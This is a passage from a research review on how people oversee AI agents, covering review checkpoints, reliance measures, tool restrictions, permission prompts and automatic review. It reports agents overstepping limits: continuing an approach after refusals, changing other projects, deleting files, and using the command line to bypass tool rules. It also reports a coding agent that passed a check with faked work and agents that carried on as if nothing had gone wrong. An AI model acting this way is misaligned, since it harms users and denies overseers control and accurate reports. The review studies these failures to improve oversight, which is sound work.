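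The researchers' model calculates which stopping points minimise the expected time for the whole job, based on how often each step goes wrong, how long people need to check it, and how long the agent needs to redo it. In their shopping task, the agent had eight steps and an 87.5 per cent chance of getting each one right, so its chance of getting all eight right was only about 34 per cent. If step 2 goes wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds at 20 seconds per step. If the user checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds.

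Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent with planted errors. People finished in an average of 229 seconds with checks along the way, 13.5 per cent faster than the 265 seconds they took with a check at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checks along the way. Each check was 38 per cent quicker because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

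Checking along the way shortened the job by about 29 per cent when the agent went wrong early and by about 2 per cent when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, checking along the way made the job 4.5 per cent longer.

These results are about speed. In the model, people recognise an error whenever they check, and the experiment did not measure how often they failed to. In 5 of the 40 trials with existing agents, people did not identify an error. The model also counts only time, so a wrong email counts as something the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high-stakes actions might need a compulsory check, however reliable the agent seems.

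People can also misjudge when to check an agent's work. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected to need few checks, although the agent often failed at it. An ordinary person deciding how closely to watch an assistant would have little besides their own judgment to rely on.

### Who should do the checking?

Some critics argue that companies expect too much of users. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and can control it. Companies tend to provide approval prompts and pause buttons, which are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, but a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

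Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its table of results was close enough to the right values to pass the laboratory's test. When the researchers reviewed its work, they discovered that it had measured only one fly and used it to represent the whole group. Even these specialists would have missed the mistake if they had checked only the result.

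Reading everything an agent writes is not realistic either. Passi and Singh describe an agent system that exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They warn that users could become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. They want companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and organisations that use agents to give supervisors enough time, training and authority.

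In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision requires. People who hand over more of a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. The argument extends a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial automation. It is plausible for agents, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI, and none of it measures ordinary people supervising an assistant over months.

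Approvals from tired users could also affect future agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a company trains its models on what users approve, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage people from looking closely.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions for review, requiring explicit confirmation before consequential ones, and planting known errors to test whether supervisors are still paying attention. They also recommend breaks, rotating staff and regular practice without AI. They anticipate the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a job is under way.

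Many of these remedies suit workplaces better than homes. A company can rotate its reviewers, but someone whose assistant pays the household bills has nobody to take turns with. For ordinary people, the assistant's maker would have to do most of what the critics ask of employers, as well as what they ask of builders. It could share the work with the user, ask the user to approve a plan, or check actions automatically.

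The case for sharing the work, as Pista does, is that people understand the result better and can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. This suits a tax spreadsheet, which the user has to understand and take responsibility for, but it is a poor fit for sorting hundreds of emails, because the user would have to be present for work they wanted to hand over.

Approving a plan takes less time. The user makes one decision at the start, when they are fresh and the agent has not yet done any harm. The plan also describes the work in terms of its purpose, which ordinary people can judge more easily than a command. But a plan can sound sensible and still be wrong, and Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such plans easily misled people. The agent may also depart from the plan. Software could prevent some of this by giving the agent only the tools that the approved plan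 needs, so that approval would also restrict the action space for that job. An agent approved to rearrange meetings, for example, would have no way to make a payment.

Automatic review has the strongest evidence for catching dangerous actions, and software doesn't get tired. Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because a language model graded the harm and people may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, but these figures cover only Claude Code.

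Michael and Roesner found that automatic review can leave the user with little control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important computer systems, although its testers were poor at spotting dangerous commands.

But the software and the testers failed in different ways. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Users know what they meant, even if they cannot read a command. A product could let software judge which actions are dangerous and ask the user only whether they wanted the result. Yan's model-review group had a similar arrangement and still approved nearly half of the overreach, so the prompts would probably also need to remind users what they originally asked for.

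## Do people rely more appropriately on an agent with narrow, clear limits?

People who can't check everything an agent does have to decide which of its work to accept unchecked. A clear limit shows them which mistakes they can stop watching for, but not how well the agent does what it is allowed to do.

### Matching trust to ability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Someone trusts a machine if they expect it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust often leads to reliance, but a user may trust an assistant and still do a job by hand because explaining it would take longer.

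Trust can fail to match a machine's abilities in several ways. Suppose an assistant gets 98 per cent of calendar changes right but only 80 per cent of expense claims. Lee and See call how closely trust matches ability calibration. It is poor if a user never checks the expense claims, which is too much trust, or re-enters every meeting by hand, which is too little. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability does. A user who feels only slightly less sure about the expense claims than about the calendar has poor resolution. Specificity is how far people trust a particular function at a particular time, rather than the machine as a whole. A user with high specificity would check the expense claims and usually leave the calendar unchecked, but watch it more closely for a while after an update.

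Narrow tools could improve the specificity of users' trust, because a user can judge each tool separately. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. An agent's tools are less independent than those controllers, because the same language model operates all of them. A model that misreads a date when it books a meeting may also misread one when it pays a bill.

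Predictable faults also damage trust less than unpredictable ones. In the experiments Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large, constant fault, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, partly by making automation simpler. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better than a more capable one that people cannot judge. This is close to the hypothesis about small action spaces, but they present it as a research question, not a finding.

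### Knowing when to switch

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of appropriate reliance. The person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which amount to this:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person's final answer was right.
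- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person's final answer was right.

For example, suppose a user looks at 100 invoices and decides whether to pay or query each one, then sees the assistant's recommendation and decides again. On 60 invoices both are right at first, and on 10 both are wrong. With only two possible answers, they agree on all 70 of these, so we can assume that the user doesn't change their mind. On another 20, only the assistant is right, and on the last 10, only the user is right. Users with different habits would get these results:

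| User | Correctly switched to the assistant's answer | Correctly kept their own answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the advice | 15 of 20 (75%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 79 of 100 |
| Always follows it | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80 of 100 |
| Never follows it | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 70 of 100 |
| Always knows who is right | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 of 100 |

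The user who always follows the assistant makes one more correct decision than the user who weighs its advice, but never catches the mistakes they know enough to catch. If narrow limits improve reliance, people should more often switch to the assistant's answer when it is right and more often keep their own when they are right. If they switch correctly more often but keep their own correct answers less often, they may just have become more willing to follow the assistant.

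Several experiments have found that people are better at switching to an AI's correct advice than at keeping their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants tended to score high on the measure of the first, relative AI reliance, and low on the measure of the second, relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, which was not a statistically significant difference. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on examples switched correctly more often than people who saw explanations based on features, but kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. These experiments varied the stakes or the explanations, but not the AI's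 range of actions.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which tested novices. It found little agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance and no dependable way to improve it. Seven experiments reported that their changes helped, five reported that their changes made things worse, and six found no clear effect.

The two measures are also awkward to apply to agents. They require the person to have an answer before the AI gives its own, but people usually delegate an errand to avoid working out the answer themselves. A researcher could ask participants which flight they would book before showing them the agent's choice, but that would make them think harder about the flight than most users would.

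### Learning when a machine is wrong

People need some idea of when the machine makes mistakes to know when to keep their own answer. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested what makes this easy to learn. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game set on an assembly line, where an AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that supplied the correct one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

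The game set the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn to recognise defects themselves. They could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of those errors, with 25 workers in each condition.

One property was how simple the rule for Marvin's errors was. Under a simple rule, Marvin might be wrong about every object that was red and square. A more complex rule might also make it wrong about objects that were small and round. Workers earned more with the simple rule. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

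Even a simple rule took a while to learn. One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost more on small blue ones. She started overriding Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds. Someone learning about a real assistant might need months to see that many mistakes, and each could cost much more than 16 cents.

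The other property was how consistently the rule held:

| Chance that Marvin is wrong about an object that fits the rule | Chance that Marvin is wrong about any other object | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose with practice, towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose with practice, towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose with practice, towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% |

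In all four versions, the best policy was to override Marvin on objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. In the last version, accepting an object outside the rule still earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), but workers saw Marvin fail on both kinds of object and barely improved. In the other versions too, workers found it harder to trust Marvin when the rule held less often.

Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. They may also have removed some who tried but found the game hard, so ordinary people might learn more slowly than the remaining workers did.

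Marvin had the same two possible answers in every version, but workers learned its errors almost perfectly in some versions and hardly at all in others. A small action space therefore doesn't make an agent's errors simple or consistent. Suppose an assistant can only accept or decline invitations. Its owner can learn to check invitations from other time zones if it always gets those wrong, but may never find a pattern if it occasionally goes wrong because of how someone has phrased a message.

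A restriction can help if it keeps the agent away from work where its mistakes are irregular. The company could let the assistant answer invitations from the owner's colleagues, whose messages follow a standard form, and leave the rest to the owner. This limits which invitations the assistant handles, and it could keep both of its actions.

Developers could also tell people where an AI tends to fail, so that they don't have to find out by losing money. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular kinds of case. Developers would need to revise these descriptions whenever the system changes. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still worsen people's results by introducing errors where they had learned to trust it. Evidence on patterns of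 error is still limited. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that few researchers had compared them.

### When the machine is nearly always right

If narrow limits make an agent reliable, people may stop watching it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The system's job was narrow and easy to describe, but that did not lead the crew to check it.

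In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch a machine noticed almost every failure. People who also had other tasks missed failures of highly reliable machines, and so did experienced pilots. The owner of an AI assistant nearly always has other things to do. Practice may help, since in one study people who took over the automated job for ten minutes afterwards noticed substantially more failures than people who had only watched.

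Paying little attention to a reliable machine can be sensible. Suppose an assistant files 500 receipts a month and misfiles one, which costs $5. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 83 minutes, so most people would be right not to bother. If the one mistake were a $5,000 payment, checking would be worth their time. A limit on how much a mistake can cost is therefore useful even if it makes people less attentive.

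A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments is the best summary of how people cope when they leave more of a job to machines. Most of the participants were students. The experiments compared degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine takes on more stages of a job (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or does more at each stage. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse.

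| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when the machine fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing the current state of the job and the machine. The evidence that it declines is the weakest of the three, because only five of the 11 experiments found a decline and two found an improvement. The trade-off was steepest in experiments that compared a version that only supplied information with one that also chose the action. In those experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90, though at most six experiments contributed to these figures.

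An agent can have a small action space and still be highly automated. For example, an assistant whose only tool pays invoices is highly automated if it decides which ones to pay and then pays them. An assistant with forty tools for searching and reading has a much larger action space, but leaves every decision to its owner. Some restrictions reduce both the action space and the degree of automation. An assistant that can save drafts but no longer send them has to leave the last step to a person. Removing permanent deletion, however, leaves the assistant just as independent in everything else it does. The meta-analysis therefore supports restrictions that return a decision to the user, and has little bearing on those that only shorten the list of tools.

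In the experiments on taking over, the machine broke down completely, whereas an agent more often keeps working but does the wrong thing. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

Research on drivers comes closer to comparing narrow and broad automation. Adaptive cruise control adjusts only a car's speed, so the driver still has to attend to the road, while highly automated driving leaves the driver free to do other things. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks lost situation awareness with either system, compared with driving by hand. Like cruise control, a narrow assistant might keep its owner attentive if the owner has to do the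 rest of the job. An assistant that completes a small job by itself gives the owner no such reason to stay involved.

### Plans that looked right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people are better at judging an agent when they take part in its work. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, most of whom had some experience with language models. Each person used a simulated assistant, running on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 model, for six errands such as repaying a credit card, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action from a fixed list.

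The experiment had four groups. One could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the result.

| | Neither | Supervised actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Trust matched the quality of the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
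| Trust matched the correctness of the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Errands completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The figures for trust in the result exclude errands where editing had made the plan worse. Taking part was also more demanding.

The assistant's original plans were flawed for three of the six errands, so a person who trusted all of them would have scored 50 per cent. People came close to trusting them all. Figures from He and colleagues imply that the two groups that could not edit distrusted about 13 per cent of both the flawed plans and the good ones. The gap between those two rates, which is the measure of error detection used for the invented email assistant, is zero.

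This result slightly understates how well people did. The researchers asked whether a plan would lead to the correct outcome but marked the answers by the quality of the plan, and the two did not always match. The plan for repaying the credit card was flawed, but it produced the right result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. The plan for the trip to Japan was faultless, but only 6 per cent of unsupervised attempts succeeded, because the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. A user can therefore approve a good plan and still get a bad result.

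Supervising the actions did help with the trip, raising the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent among people who could not edit the plan. Editing helped a little with a currency exchange. The assistant had put two transactions into one step, but each step could trigger only one action, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and people who could edit had a button for splitting a step, but only 10 per cent of those who just edited and 13 per cent of those who also supervised the actions got the right result. Editing could also do harm. The plan for the alarm was already correct, but among people who did not supervise the actions, the success rate was 95 per cent without editing and 75 per cent with it.

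People who edited plans could open a list describing every action the assistant might use. The assistant had the same actions in all four groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether a shorter list would have helped. But it shows that people with a fixed list, a readable plan and a chance to step in can still trust bad plans about as often as good ones.

### The email sent without a preview

People may still want an agent to have different limits for different jobs. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

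| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted OpenClaw more with some functions than others, so in Lee and See's terms their trust was specific to the function. The importance of the task doesn't explain the pattern, because students cared least about OpenClaw asking them first in the assignment task, where submitting the wrong file could have been the most serious mistake. In that task, OpenClaw only identified the file, and the student could check it before doing anything, whereas the email reached another person and could not be recalled.

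All 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had not acted without authorisation. Sending the email was part of the assigned task, so it doesn't count as overreach as defined here. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it, but still thought a person should review the message first. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder.

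Poor work may also have contributed to the regret, since students rated the email the least successful of the five tasks. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so they cannot tell whether students objected mainly because it was irreversible, because someone else would see it, or for another reason. The students also knew much more about software than ordinary people do.

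An assistant that could save drafts but not send them would have prevented this regret, though the user would have had to click once more. A preview with a "send" button would do much the same if people read it. The study recorded what students wanted and did not test whether they would have noticed a mistake in a preview. In Yan's experiment, people with "ask" rules felt highly in control while approving most of the overreach they were shown. People using Microsoft's redesigned summary were more confident when they missed errors.

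### Narrowing the person's choices instead

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) found that people did clearly better with fewer choices, but the study limited the person's choices rather than the agent's. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires. A trained AI agent narrowed the player's options to a smaller set of actions, and the player chose one. A separate algorithm set how much freedom the player had.

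People with this help did about 30 per cent better than people who played alone, and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent playing by itself. So the players improved on the agent's own play, even though the agent had already ruled out some of their options.

The wildfire game is almost the reverse of restricting an assistant. In the game, the AI removes options based on the current situation, and the person makes the final choice. When a company restricts an assistant, it removes options in advance for every situation, the AI chooses among the rest, and the person has to notice if the choice is wrong. The players did not need to know when to trust the AI. They had to pick an action every time, so they could not let a mistake through by approving whatever the AI proposed. Their improved scores are not evidence that people would supervise an assistant better if it had fewer tools.

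An assistant could use the same arrangement for some errands. It could search hundreds of flights and offer three, leaving the user to choose and book one. This would lower the degree of automation from choosing an action to supplying information, the boundary where the meta-analysis found the steepest trade-off. It would suit decisions that depend on the user's own preferences, such as whether a cheaper fare is worth a 5 a.m. start. It would not help if the assistant misread the date and offered three flights on the wrong day, unless the user noticed.

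## What can still go wrong within a small set of actions, and what does the limit cost?

Taking tools away makes some mistakes impossible, but the agent can still make all the others, and it may no longer be able to finish the job.

### Counting the possibilities

An agent with four tools can use any of them at each step, so ten steps allow 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. With forty tools, there are 40¹⁰, or about ten million billion. Going from forty tools to four removes nearly all the possible sequences, but a person reading one per second would still need 12 days to read the rest.

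That count leaves out the details the agent fills in for each action. Suppose an assistant's only tool makes payments, to any of 20 people and for any whole number of dollars up to 500. There are 10,000 possible payments, and so 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten. Counted this way, this assistant has far more possible outcomes than one with forty tools and no details to fill in.

A competent agent would never try most of these sequences, so their number doesn't measure how unpredictable an agent is. But there are too many for anyone to predict what an agent will do by going through them all, even when the list of tools is short.

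A restriction on actions guarantees something about every possible sequence of them. If the assistant can pay only three people, in whole-dollar amounts of at most $300, there are still about 3 × 10²⁹ possible sequences of ten payments. But no sequence includes a payment to anyone else, and none totals more than $3,000. The user can rely on this without predicting which payments the assistant will make. The limit does not ensure that a bill is due, that the money goes to the right person among the three, or that the assistant didn't pay the same bill last week.

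Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. Reading a bank statement and emailing a friend may each be harmless, but an agent that does both can reveal the user's finances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested software that takes the order of actions into account. Once an agent has read any data, the software asks for approval before an action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

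The researchers applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have produced 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. All 11 of the extra cases involved visits to web pages, which the rule treated as a possible way to leak data. The replay did not test whether anyone would have refused the requests.

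### One action that contains the others

A tool that runs commands counts as one tool, but it can do the work of most of the others. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared how two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, performed with their normal tools and with a single tool that runs code. The agents worked on 100 changes to existing software and a set of computing tasks. Their success rates with the two sets of tools differed by less than three percentage points. Reducing the number of tools to one therefore left the agents able to do about as much as before.

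A user who approves a command that runs a script, such as `python3 setup.py`, approves everything the script does, including starting other scripts. An agent that can edit files can also change the script after the user has approved it. If the user chose "don't ask again" for that command, their approval also covers contents that didn't exist when they gave it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* documents how often this matters in 290 reports about 13 products, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The researchers looked for causes in all 290 but measured damage only in the 207 cases of confirmed harm or demonstrated attack, leaving out cases where the relevant fact was unknown. The percentages below are therefore not all shares of the same total.

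| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The command line offered a way around a rule on the agent's other tools | 27% | All 290 reports |
| The harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on | 42% | Incidents and attacks where the extent was known |
| Some or all of the loss was permanent | 40% | Incidents and attacks where this was known |
| The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% | Incidents and attacks where its reaction was known |

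People are more likely to report damage than uneventful use, so none of these figures shows how often agents damage files in normal use. But they do show that the command line lets agents bypass rules on other tools in cases besides OpenCode's Plan mode. In 52 reports, software that looked for dangerous commands failed because many different commands can delete a file, and the same command can have different effects.

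Many users remove this protection themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance. It says 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed whole programming languages such as Python. Allowing Python still gives the agent broad powers, because a Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs.

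Anthropic does not say whether the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. On the first reading, which is more natural, 48 per cent of active users had given the agent almost unlimited access, including nearly everyone who had written a rule. On the second, the figure is about 24 per cent of active users. Either way, many people who work with software had made a rule that covered far more than its name suggested. In auto mode, Claude Code sets these broad rules aside so that the commands go through its automatic check.

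### Within the permissions but beyond the task

An agent can also obey every limit and still do more than the user wanted. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files. The lounge pass in Yan's experiment was a similar case.

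The researchers dropped a survey question about unexpected behaviour because its ready-made answers were too restrictive, so the study does not show how common such cases are. But of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions, 67 per cent said they were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task. People who give a broad permission in advance lose the chance to make that judgement.

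Refusing a request also may not stop an agent from pursuing the same outcome another way. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. This would be easier with a small set of tools that offered only one way to do each thing, because refusing an action would then also prevent its outcome.

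### What a fixed set of tools costs

Developers have good reasons to give agents more freedom. A 2024 system called CodeAct let agents write short programs instead of making one structured tool call at a time. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeAct raised success by up to 20 per cent on tasks that needed several tools, with 30 per cent fewer turns.

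Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Eleven did at least as well when they wrote code, and two of the newest scored 10.6 percentage points higher. Three older models scored 20 to 27 points lower, mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. The test checked whether each model requested the right operations with the right details, but did not carry them out on real services.

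Both methods offered the same operations, so letting an agent write code need not give it more power. The code could run in a closed environment that allows only the permitted operations. But the agent would still be harder to supervise, because a ten-line program is harder for most people to read than "send email" with the blanks filled in.

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks, such as editing slides or renaming audio tracks, in 18 desktop applications. Some agents could only click, type and scroll, while others could only use a fixed set of operations written for each application. The best screen agent completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best agent with fixed operations.

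Those two agents used different models. With the same model, GPT-5.4, the success rates were much further apart, at 59.1 per cent with the screen and 24.3 per cent with the fixed operations. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failures by the best fixed-operation agent and attributed 93.8 per cent of them to operations that were missing or did not work as described. When they added what was missing, the agent's success rate rose to 69.3 per cent. They used the test's own checks to decide what to add, so this is an estimate of what a complete set could achieve, not how a product would perform.

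The result suggests that how much a restriction hampers an assistant depends more on which operations are missing than on how many remain. An assistant for one calendar needs far fewer operations than one for 18 applications, so its maker is more likely to include everything its users need. If the maker leaves out something common, such as changing one meeting in a weekly series, users will notice the limit mainly as a job the assistant can't do.

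Other comparisons also depend on the tasks. In *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0 per cent of 343 tasks using the screen and 67.2 per cent using the command line and scripts. However, it took 622 seconds per task with the screen and only 141 with the command line. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that command-line agents beat screen agents by 27 to 47 per cent on 45 phone tasks, but the researchers had chosen those tasks to suit the command line.

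### When fewer tools help the agent

A long list of tools can also make an agent perform worse. GitHub, which hosts software projects, reported in 2025 that its Copilot coding assistant succeeded 2 to 5 percentage points more often when it started with 13 built-in tools instead of about 40. With the full list, it sometimes ignored instructions or used tools it didn't need. However, the shorter list didn't limit what Copilot could do by much, because the 13 tools included the command line and Copilot could open groups of other tools when it needed them.

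In *HumanMCP* (2026), three older small models became about 10 percentage points less likely to find the right tool as the list grew from 10 to 100 tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that accuracy fell sharply when more tools were available, but the tasks with more tools were probably harder too.

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three small open models on 119 tasks, such as looking up and updating records, in an invented office with 42 tools. The tasks stayed the same across versions of the test, but in some versions a separate small model first picked the tools for each task. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

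| Model | All 42 tools | Tools picked for the task | Writing code | Picked tools and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 67.2% |

Picking tools clearly helped only Nemotron, the weakest model. Rai found no reliable benefit from adding tool picking to code, even after doubling the number of tasks. The tasks came from only 21 templates, so small differences between the columns may not hold elsewhere. A stronger model may gain little from a shorter list. If so, the case for shortening it depends on whether that improves safety and helps the person supervising.

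### Do people switch tight limits off?

Users sometimes switch off the limits that protect them. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The researchers argue that restrictive rules lead users to bypass them. They found 41 reports in which a sandbox, a closed area for running commands, had blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it. Repeated offers to run a blocked command outside the sandbox encouraged people to disable it entirely.

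Anthropic's figures measure how many users avoid permission prompts, but not how many reject tight limits. The company reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, which includes people who did so only once, for something harmless. It also reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, but one heavy user may account for many of those sessions.

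In the practitioner survey, 56 per cent of the 107 respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't have to pay constant attention. This is close to the hypothesis that a small action space makes oversight easier, although it comes from someone who works with software. About 21 per cent of respondents approved requests by default, and 22 per cent refused to give blanket permission.

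None of these studies gave tight limits to some users and loose limits to similar users, then compared how many in each group switched them off. People will probably tolerate a limit that rarely gets in their way and remove one that blocks a job they need done. A product can also separate prompts from firm limits. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a rule that forbids an action still applies when the user has bypassed the prompts, so someone tired of answering prompts can stop them without allowing everything they had forbidden.

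### Limits on details, undo and tools for one job

Besides removing tools for good, a company could limit the details of an action, make it reversible, or give the agent only the tools for the current job. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's bill of $240. These remedies would prevent different mistakes:

| Mistake | Saved payees only, at most $300 each | At most $300 a day in total | One hour to cancel a payment | Payment tool only |
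|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $2,400 | Prevented | Prevented | If the user notices | Not prevented |
| Pays $240 to a stranger | Prevented | Not prevented | If the user notices | Not prevented |
| Pays the bill twice that day | Not prevented | Prevented | If the user notices | Not prevented |
| Emails the bill to the wrong person | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |

Limits on recipients and amounts are easy to explain, and ordinary software can enforce them. But most such limits apply to one action at a time, so an assistant with a $300 limit on each payment can spend $3,000 in ten payments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A daily spending limit is simple to set, but it's less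 clear how to set a similar limit for private information, because ten harmless details may together reveal something sensitive.

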